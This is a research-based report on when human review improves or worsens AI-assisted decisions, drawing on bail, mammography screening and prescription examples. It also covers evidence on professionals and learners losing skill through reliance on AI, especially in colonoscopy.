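Suppose an AI recommends whether to renew 1,000 prescriptions and is right about 900 of them. Two reviewers each catch half of its mistakes, but one of them is much quicker to overrule it:

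| | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice overturned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 900 |
| Selective reviewer | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 (2%) | 932 |
| Suspicious reviewer | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 860 |

If the AI is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong advice and overturns a share r of its right advice, then

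final accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

The reviewer improves on the AI only if c ÷ r is greater than a ÷ (1 − a). If the AI is 90% accurate, the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If it is 99% accurate, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. The selective reviewer, at 25 times, would improve on the 90% accurate AI but make the 99% accurate AI's results worse. Out of 1,000 recommendations from the 99% accurate AI, this reviewer would correct five wrong ones and wrongly overturn about 20 right ones, leaving about 975 right instead of 990.

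A clinic that upgrades its software should therefore test its reviewers again, because a review that used to prevent errors may now add them. The formula gives all errors equal weight, but a reviewer who stops five dangerous renewals and delays 20 harmless ones may still be well worth having.

### What the experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, a small effect).

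The result depended heavily on the task and on who was better at it:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 |

One team ran the same experiment on several tasks. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. When they had to classify pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the arithmetic of the two reviewers. It also implies that human review tends to lose its value as the AI overtakes the reviewers.

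In more than 95% of the combinations the experiments tested, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its advice made no significant difference.

Few of these experiments used generative AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so most of these experiments couldn't show whether the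 person added anything.

Combinations in which people and AI divided the work did better on both measures in the update. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in 2024. These links are tentative, because experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, two sets of experiments with little overlap, on different generations of AI, had the same overall result. An organisation may want a person to approve every decision for reasons of respect or accountability, but this won't necessarily make the decisions more accurate.

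### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

Most of those experiments took place outside real institutions, but one randomised trial ran in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a defendant's first hearing, the judge requires cash bail or accepts a "signature bond", which needs no deposit. In about half the cases, chosen at random, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, the risk tool mentioned earlier. It gave separate scores for the risks of missing court and committing a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning of violent crime. A formula combined these with the county's tolerance for risk to recommend cash bail or a signature bond.

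In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed the first 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. The tool had some influence, but it didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions on any of the three outcomes.

The comparison has to deal with selective labels, since nobody knows what defendants given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Random assignment solves part of the problem. An example with invented numbers shows how:

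1. In each group the judge sees 1,000 defendants and gives 750 of them a signature bond.
2. Without the tool, 150 of those 750 commit a new crime and 600 don't. With the tool, 140 do and 610 don't.
3. Chance decided who went into which group, so both should contain about the same number of people who would offend on a signature bond, even though nobody knows that number.
4. With the tool, the judge must therefore have set cash bail for ten more would-be offenders and ten fewer harmless people, which makes 20 fewer mistakes.

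In the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no such improvement.

They also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. No group in the trial worked that way, so they could calculate only a range. Even so, the tool would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have caused no trouble than the judge did, especially non-white defendants. Meta's Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge. The Llama result is weak evidence about current AI, because the model dates from 2024 and received only the facts that go into the risk score.

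The result may still be consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that an algorithm could outperform New York's judges. Their algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, and they set it to jail no more people than the judges did. The Dane County recommendations, by contrast, partly reflect how much risk the county was willing to accept, so the tool may have ranked defendants reasonably well and still recommended cash bail too often.

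The trial may also understate the tool's influence, because the same judge decided cases with and without it and may have learned from the scores how to assess the other defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their interim results only as an illustration of the method. In an earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues also found little overall effect, but they saw hints that the tool made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with high-risk men. Opposite changes like these can nearly cancel out in an average, so a court should look at each group separately.

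A later Utah trial of the same tool may give clearer answers. *Triage Score* (2026) uses records of everything the judges could see, including the arrest affidavits, to estimate how judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone would each perform.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden's breast screening programme provides the best evidence of people and AI succeeding together. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to reading with AI support. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

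1. The AI gave each woman's scans a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total.
3. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious spots, but the software hid these marks at first, and the radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of their reading.
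4. The radiologists decided which women to call back. Their instructions were to call back the riskiest 1% unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.

The arrangement therefore combined triage with advisory use. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results in The Lancet. The table adds the counts of readings and false alarms from Hernström and colleagues, and the counts of later cancers from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

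| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group. The saving in hours may differ, because radiologists may take longer over a scan when they read it alone or when it is high-risk.

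The trial's main measure was the rate of "interval cancers", which doctors find between a clear screening and the next one. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the statistical uncertainty runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so ecancer's statement that AI-supported screening "reduces" these diagnoses by 12% is too strong.

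The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation, because the AI-supported group had 420 cancers in total and the other group had 355, although random assignment should have made the groups similar. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the other 65 were presumably cancers that double reading would have missed and that would not have appeared within two years. If the AI group had also had 355 cancers, 82 of them found between screenings, the share found at screening would have been 77%.

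Some of those 65 cancers would have become dangerous, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, so the women would have been treated unnecessarily (doctors call this overdiagnosis). The evidence so far is mixed. None of the additional very early cancers (not yet spread into surrounding tissue) were of the lowest grade. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the least aggressive grade, from 67 to 100. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths. Later screening rounds should help clarify this, because the AI-supported group ought to have fewer cancers left to find.

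Despite these reservations, the radiologists found more cancers with almost half the readings and nearly the same number of false alarms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two other studies with weaker designs, without random assignment, in which AI support raised detection by 17% and 18%. Many Swedish regions have started to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

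The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so we don't know whether the radiologists improved on the AI. They may not have needed to improve on it to beat the old system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms. The AI caught 54.1% of the cancers that emerged over 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist, though it correctly cleared slightly fewer healthy women (94.3% compared with 95.2%). When the researchers then ran it at 12 screening sites, they had to reset the threshold for flagging a scan because the new scans differed too much from the old ones.

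### Why the Swedish arrangement may have worked

In double reading, two radiologists read every scan, although only about six women in 1,000 had a cancer that screening could find. The AI let the clinics reserve the second radiologist for the scans most likely to need one.

Knowing the score may also have helped the radiologist who read a scan alone. Hernström and colleagues wanted to create a "beneficial bias". A faint shadow is more likely to be cancer in a high-risk scan than in a low-risk one, so a radiologist who knows the score can look harder at shadows in high-risk scans and dismiss those in low-risk scans more readily. But the radiologist may also dismiss a real cancer that the AI has scored too low, as the British readers seem to have done in the experiment on missing prompts. The Swedish radiologists did find fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see, with AI than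 without it (31 compared with 40), although a difference that small may be due to chance.

Hiding the marks gave radiologists a chance to form their own view first. They didn't always defer to the AI. They were instructed to call back nearly all the women in its highest-risk group, but called back only 38.9%. If they had called back every woman the AI flagged, there would have been many more false alarms.

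The advice was also easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot and decide within moments whether it seems suspicious. Sánchez suggests that this is why AI has helped more with searching images than with open-ended diagnosis, where checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same thought as making one. A colonoscopy trial with 685 patients supports the idea. Software that pointed out possible growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. But none of the studies Sánchez reviewed tested the explanation directly.

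The radiologists were mostly experienced, and they could learn from the follow-up tests of the women they called back. The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues think practice with the AI may explain the increase. The trial tested the whole arrangement, so we can't tell which feature mattered most. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, combined AI with radiologists in other ways and found only 4% to 5% more cancers, but they also used different software. A hospital that buys the same AI without adopting the rest of the arrangement can't count on the same results.

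### Choosing between advisory use and triage

When the software only advises, a doctor with 200 renewals to approve in an hour has 18 seconds for each. If the software settles 160 routine requests itself and passes on the other 40, the doctor has a minute and a half for each of those, which is enough to open the patient's record. But no doctor sees the 160, so any mistake among them reaches the patient.

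The safety of triage therefore depends on how many serious cases the software labels routine. The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of what appears to be the same AI. The older one, version 1.7 as in the Swedish trial, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rules, the older version would have sent about one such cancer in eight to a single radiologist, and the newer one about one in 15. If the lower scores had been handled entirely by AI, nobody would have looked at those scans. The Swedish clinics reduced this risk by having at least one radiologist read every scan.

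A clinic can also keep the AI's opinion from influencing people. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader and sent high-risk scans to a joint discussion even if both radiologists had passed them. This worked better than the conventional method. Radiologists can't defer to a result they haven't seen, but they still have to do all the first readings.

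Advisory use makes most sense when the person can check the advice quickly and either is at least as good as the AI or knows something it doesn't. A doctor who has just spoken to a patient about bruising is in that position. Triage makes more sense when there are too many cases for anyone to consider properly, the software can reliably recognise the easy ones, and mistakes on those are rarely serious. Doctors should still review a random sample of the cases the software settled, because otherwise the clinic won't find out if it was wrong about which cases are routine.

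The choice is difficult when the AI is clearly better than its reviewers and checking its advice takes as long as deciding from scratch. Using the AI only as an adviser may then lose much of its accuracy without saving any time. The organisation has to either let the AI decide or accept more errors to keep the decision with a person, and the right choice depends on what the decision is about.

A clinic can test these options by randomly assigning renewal requests to doctors alone, to doctors with advice and to triage. It should record the AI's own answer to every request before a doctor sees it. The panel that judges the decisions against the full records can then score the AI alone with little extra work.

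### Building an AI for handover

In triage, the software decides which cases people see. People can also choose which cases to hand to the software and let it act on them without review. Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study this second arrangement in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*. They prove that pairing people with the most accurate AI can give much worse results than pairing them with one built for the cases they will hand over.

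They give the example of software that books flights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traveller makes equal numbers of personal and business trips, half in the cheap season and half in the expensive one. The traveller knows the purpose of the trip but not the state of the market. The software knows the market but not the purpose, so it must set one maximum price for each season:

| Trip | Right maximum price | Most accurate AI | AI built for handover |
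|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, cheap season | $100 | $350 | $100 |
| Personal, expensive season | $300 | $450 | $300 |
| Business, cheap season | $600 | $350 | $100 |
| Business, expensive season | $600 | $450 | $300 |

Greenwood and colleagues square each error, so large errors count for more. By that measure, the most accurate AI gives an answer halfway between the right answers for personal and business trips, and its average squared error is 42,500. But this traveller would never use it. For business trips, the traveller already knows the answer is $600. For personal trips, the traveller would guess $200 and be wrong by only $100, while the AI would be wrong by $150 or $250.

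The AI built for handover is much worse on its own, with an average squared error of 85,000, because it is very inaccurate on business trips. But the traveller keeps those and hands over the personal trips, and together they get every price right. Choosing software by its overall accuracy would therefore have meant choosing the wrong product.

Designers have to work out which cases people will hand over to the AI, and that changes with the AI's design. Greenwood and colleagues show that finding the best design is computationally hard in general. In their simulations, a designer who repeatedly retrained the AI on the cases users gave it often got good results, though not always the best ones.

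The basic model assumes that people know how well they and the AI do on each kind of case they can recognise. The German and American experiments on charitable donations give some reason to doubt this, because people delegated more often when they found the choice difficult. If doctors did the same with software designed for routine renewals, they would give it the cases it handles worst. Doctors may also be unable to tell which cases are routine. For example, a renewal can look routine to a doctor who doesn't know that another hospital has stopped the drug. A specialised AI should therefore refuse cases outside its field when it can recognise them, and the clinic needs to test it on the requests that doctors actually send.

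### Does a human reviewer excuse a bad tool?

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, while others require officials to keep their discretion or require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all of them rely on abilities that people mostly lack. London police officers, for instance, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In several American courts, judges overrode recommendations to release defendants and so jailed more people.

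Green's larger complaint is that human oversight lets an agency adopt a tool it couldn't otherwise defend. The agency can admit that its algorithm makes mistakes and promise that an official will catch them. If the official misses one, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Green calls the result "a false sense of security". The Wisconsin Supreme Court's acceptance of COMPAS fits this description, because the court knew the tool was imperfect and relied on judges' discretion to make up for it.

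The objection is strong against any policy that assumes review will work, but it goes too far as a general claim about what people can do. The Swedish radiologists rejected most of the AI's most urgent alarms without losing the gain in detection. The Dane County judge often overrode the tool's recommendations for cash bail and imposed it unnecessarily less often than the tool alone would have. But that court also illustrates Green's complaint, because the judge protected defendants from a harsh tool, which could make the tool look acceptable even though the judge did about as well without it.

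One could reply to Green that organisations can design and test oversight like any other part of the system, and he largely agrees. Before an agency uses an algorithm, he would require it to publish evidence that its reviewers improve the algorithm's decisions, and to win public approval. That seems a reasonable demand of a benefits office, which can run a trial before it puts anyone's income at risk.

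Such a trial has to measure how often reviewers accept wrong recommendations and how often they overturn right ones. The office could mix old claims whose correct answers are known into reviewers' ordinary work, with wrong recommendations attached to some. Reviewers should work at their normal speed during the trial.

Counting how often reviewers disagree with the AI is a poor substitute for testing how well they work together, although Green found that some guidance treats frequent agreement as a sign that reviewers aren't really checking. If an AI gets ten claims in 1,000 wrong and reviewers overrule it in 5% of cases because their manager expects them to, at least 40 of those 50 interventions will replace a right decision with a wrong one.

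## Measuring what happens to human skill

Most experiments on people working with AI test them only once, at their current level of skill. A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's mistakes this year may correct fewer after two years of reading its answers before forming their own. The selective reviewer in the earlier example raised an AI's correct decisions from 900 to 932 out of 1,000 by catching 50 of its 100 mistakes. If that reviewer later catches only 20, the total drops to 902, and if they catch fewer than 18, the results are worse than the AI's own.

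Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a machine for it. It matters even when a handover goes well, because people still have to notice the software's errors and take over when it fails or meets a case it can't handle. Today's doctors also train the next ones.

Some skills can safely disappear. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, he says, they can handle many of those complications without opening it. The old skill became less necessary because surgeons had gained another way to handle the emergency. But when a clinic's renewal software goes down for a day, the clinic has only its doctors to fall back on.

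### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Experienced doctors may lose skill when they work with AI, and trainees who work with it from the start may never acquire that skill. Researchers can measure the loss by comparing experienced doctors with their own earlier results. Trainees have no earlier results, so researchers have to compare them with trainees who learned without AI.

Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people build an ability by attempting something, failing and revising, so a trainee whose AI does the attempting and revising gets no practice and might fail to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) cites Beane's research on a similar problem in surgery before generative AI. Surgical robots let the expert at the console do most of the operation, so trainees took less part. The approved ways of learning stopped working,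 and some trainees had to find their own.

People can get good results with AI assistance even if they lack the skill to work without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) quotes an editorial warning that AI could become a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until someone takes it away.

### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

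Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. Because of a related trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations on the days without AI with those from the three months before the software was introduced. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software.

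| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, or about a fifth, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on.

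Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with AI or without it, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have caused the fall. For example, the centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out.

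The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, though Zhou thinks other differences between the groups probably remain.

The last column of the table gives a further reason for doubt. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If the software helps detection, the rate should have risen. Either the patients or the working conditions had become less favourable for everyone, or the doctors' skill had declined so much that even AI couldn't make up for it, and the study's data aren't enough to show which.

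The fall was also uneven. Detection dropped from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women in the study. Among the 14 men it dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The two centres with the best results beforehand fell furthest, but unusually good results tend to drift back towards the average anyway.

Critics cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) add that detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not decline, with 0.062 found per examination before and 0.063 afterwards. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. That conclusion seems too strong, because a doctor whose attention slips would presumably miss small, faint growths first. But patients may have lost less than the headline figure suggests.

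The Polish result is a good reason to test for deskilling elsewhere. As an estimate of how much skill doctors lose, it is weak.

### A Norwegian trial that took the AI away

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, planned their study in advance and followed the same doctors through three phases: before AI, with AI and after its removal. (Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one.) Between November 2021 and June 2025, 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies behind them, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The table shows how often they found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across:

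| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once it was taken away, neither group performed significantly differently than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. Among the less experienced doctors, three got worse, two got better and two stayed about the same.

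This doesn't refute the Polish study, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling might fade once doctors work without AI again. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths under 5 millimetres, so it could miss a decline in spotting those.

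The finding of "no significant change" also doesn't rule out a fairly large one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of uncertainty includes a fall from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Among the less experienced doctors, some did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. This group had also been learning for about 17 months between the first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden some harm from the AI. Doctors judged the size of polyps by eye, which may be why the less experienced ones appeared to find more than the experienced ones.

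Two other studies are mildly reassuring. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms, and found no decline in detection in the rooms without AI. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI did better than those who had trained conventionally. Six people are too few to settle the question, but the result goes against the fear that AI always stops trainees from learning.

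### Practising with the answers to hand

Researchers can randomly assign AI to students more easily than to hospitals, so classroom experiments give clearer evidence about cause and effect. Yao describes one by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics. A standard ChatGPT interface raised their practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints also raised practice grades, but did not lower exam grades.

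*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students who did worse in the exam hadn't realised they were learning less. It also cites experiments that found a similar pattern in creative tasks, coding, reading comprehension and fraction problems.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored lower on average in a quiz on the library. Yao reports that developers with AI who asked it for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. This difference is weaker evidence than the average loss, because the developers chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn.

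A three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers comes closer to professional life. AI improved the documents that the lawyers drafted with it. The lawyers then did a task without AI. The senior ones outperformed colleagues who had never had the tool, so using it seems to have taught them something. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Autor and colleagues think that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

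These experiments are mostly about acquiring skills, and they suggest that AI poses a greater risk to beginners' skills than to experts'. The Norwegian trainees don't fit that pattern, perhaps because their software marks a growth that they then look at and remove, which helps them learn. A chatbot that solves the whole equation leaves the student with nothing to do. A junior doctor who reads "renew" next to a patient's name is more like the student, unless the software also shows which test results it relied on.

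### Which skills fade in pilots

Pilots have flown with automation for decades. Casner and colleagues (2014), as summarised by Margondai and colleagues, found that pilots largely kept their manual skills but got worse at the mental tasks of keeping track of the aircraft's situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Automation also made their minds wander more.

If medicine is similar, a routine test could easily miss the damage. A doctor who has relied on renewal software for years will still know the usual dose of a blood pressure drug, but may have lost the habit of asking whether another hospital has stopped it. To find out, the clinic would have to test its doctors on records with something missing or wrong.

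### The case for letting machines do the thinking

Earlier tools have a mostly good record, despite very old warnings that tools would make people stupid. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving. A review of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults linked the use of technology to a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though that may be partly because people stop using technology when their cognition declines. Habitual users of satellite navigation, however, had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline in it over three years.

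Masley, in *The lump of cognition fallacy*, gives the argument behind the optimism. Economists speak of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that one person's job must come at another's expense. Masley thinks that critics of chatbots make the same mistake about thinking. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People worry that whatever thinking a machine does leaves less for them.
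2. But thinking usually produces more to think about.
3. People have always handed mental work to maps, books, institutions and one another, and this has freed them for harder questions.
4. So handing work to a chatbot need not reduce how much people think, any more than hiring a research assistant does.

The argument is a good answer to the claim that using AI is always lazy. It is less useful to a hospital, which needs its staff to have particular skills, not to do a certain total amount of thinking. A radiologist who uses the saved time to talk to patients may think as hard as before and still get worse at reading scans.

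Masley also makes exceptions that cover much of this report's subject. He thinks people should keep doing work that builds tacit knowledge they will need later. He wouldn't hand a problem that is "deathly important to get right" to anyone he didn't fully trust, so he doesn't give very high-stakes decisions to chatbots.

*Outsourcing thinking*, a blogger's reply, accepts that there is no fixed stock of thinking but argues that it matters what people think about. Boring work often builds knowledge that people use elsewhere. The blogger, a researcher, could leave all project administration to a chatbot, but would then lose the feel for the project that high-level decisions depend on. Similarly, jazz pianists learn to improvise by playing existing tunes repeatedly. This is a plausible reason for doctors to keep handling some routine renewals, since they learn to recognise odd cases by seeing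 ordinary ones. But the argument rests on personal experience and doesn't show how many ordinary cases are enough.

Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might affect human skill differently from calculators because it can compose people's thoughts for them, while earlier tools took over only storage and calculation. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support.

Evidence from workplaces that use AI is also mixed. Yao cites a study of a call centre where workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Chess players who trained with computers gained about 11 rating points a year, and most of the gains went to weaker players. But a chess computer replaces the opponent, so players still have to find their own moves, and they must compete without it because tournaments ban it.

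### Keeping the useful part of the practice

In his own study, Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. He couldn't see who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in their practice records, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among ordinary users, stronger signs went with slower improvement. Users whose signs were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. There was no clear link among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, a larger shift towards AI-style practice went with higher team scores.

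Yao's explanation is that many ordinary users let AI replace their practice, while the qualifying rounds select people who used it to practise better. This is reasonable, but the evidence is ambiguous. A programmer who solves a problem at the first attempt may just be good, and the shift in practice style didn't coincide closely with the release of the AI tools. Even so, two people can produce the same work with AI and differ greatly in what they can do without it, and only a test without AI will show the difference.

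Can an organisation steer people towards the better kind of use without taking the AI away? Maier and colleagues tried in an online experiment with 704 people, who practised fractions with an AI assistant and then took a test without it. The assistant offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only if the learner asked for one. The researchers tested two ways to discourage such requests, separately and together:

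- Feedback between exercises told learners how much help they had been asking for and what that meant for their skills, and prompted them to think about whether they understood the method.
- A reward gave 10 points for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 points if the learner had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 point if the learner had asked for the full answer.

The feedback cut the odds that learners would ask for the full answer by about half (an odds ratio of 0.47) and raised the odds of success in the later test by about half (1.51). A learner with an even chance of getting a test question right would have a 60% chance with the feedback. The researchers found no evidence that the reward changed either result.

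The finding is encouraging because the feedback is easy to provide and leaves the AI fully available. But the experiment used fractions in an online setting, and the result may not carry over to a hospital ward, where doctors are short of time and nobody has asked them to learn anything. People may also start to ignore the message after seeing it every day for a year.

Bruce Schneier, in *Should You Use AI for a Task?*, offers a simpler rule for deciding which tasks people should keep. He tells his public policy students to ask whether a task is more like work or the gym. A forklift is fine for moving heavy boxes across a room, but it defeats the purpose at the gym, where the point is to do the lifting yourself. Schneier applies the rule only if the AI is reliable and secure and its mistakes are few and correctable. He admits that his students hear this speech in every class and still use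 AI for their essays.

One of Schneier's readers objected that hardly any task is purely work or purely gym, since people mostly develop as a side effect of getting things done. A programmer who tracks down a bug also learns how the code works. This is a serious problem for the rule in professional life. The rule is more useful if an organisation considers who is doing the task as well as the task itself. Checking renewals may be mostly work for a doctor with 20 years' experience and mostly gym for one in the first year of practice. The clinic could then give the software to the first doctor and have the second decide each case before seeing the software's answer. Schneier notes that nobody pays people to go to the gym, so the clinic would have to pay for the extra time.

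### When lost skill cancels the gain

Suppose that an AI improves results when it is on, but people do worse than before when it is off. Whether patients gain overall depends on how often people have to work without it. Let *a* be the performance with AI, *h₀* the unaided performance before the AI arrived and *h₁* the unaided performance now. If a share *s* of cases is done without AI, average performance is

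(1 − s) × a + s × h₁

The gain has disappeared when this equals *h₀*, which happens when

s = (a − h₀) ÷ (a − h₁)

Taken at face value, the Polish figures give an h₀ of 28.4% and an h₁ of 22.4%. If AI raises detection by four points, to 32.4%, the break-even share is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. Patients are then better off on average, despite the loss of skill, as long as doctors do fewer than 40% of colonoscopies without AI. If the AI were off for only 1% of examinations, average detection would be 32.3%, and almost the whole gain would remain.

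The four points are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Detection with AI | Basis | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| 32.4% | A gain of 4 points, close to that in US Veterans hospitals | 40% |
| 36.4% | A gain of 8 points, as in pooled randomised trials | 57% |
| 25.3% | The rate with AI on at the Polish centres | None: there is no gain to cancel |

The first figure is close to the result of a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans hospitals. Calafiore reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The second comes from 44 trials that Zhou cites, in which detection was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison group may already have lost skill from using AI on other patients. Zhou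 replies that one would have to check each trial's design to know. Her clinic at Stanford found no significant benefit in a three-month trial and stopped using the software.

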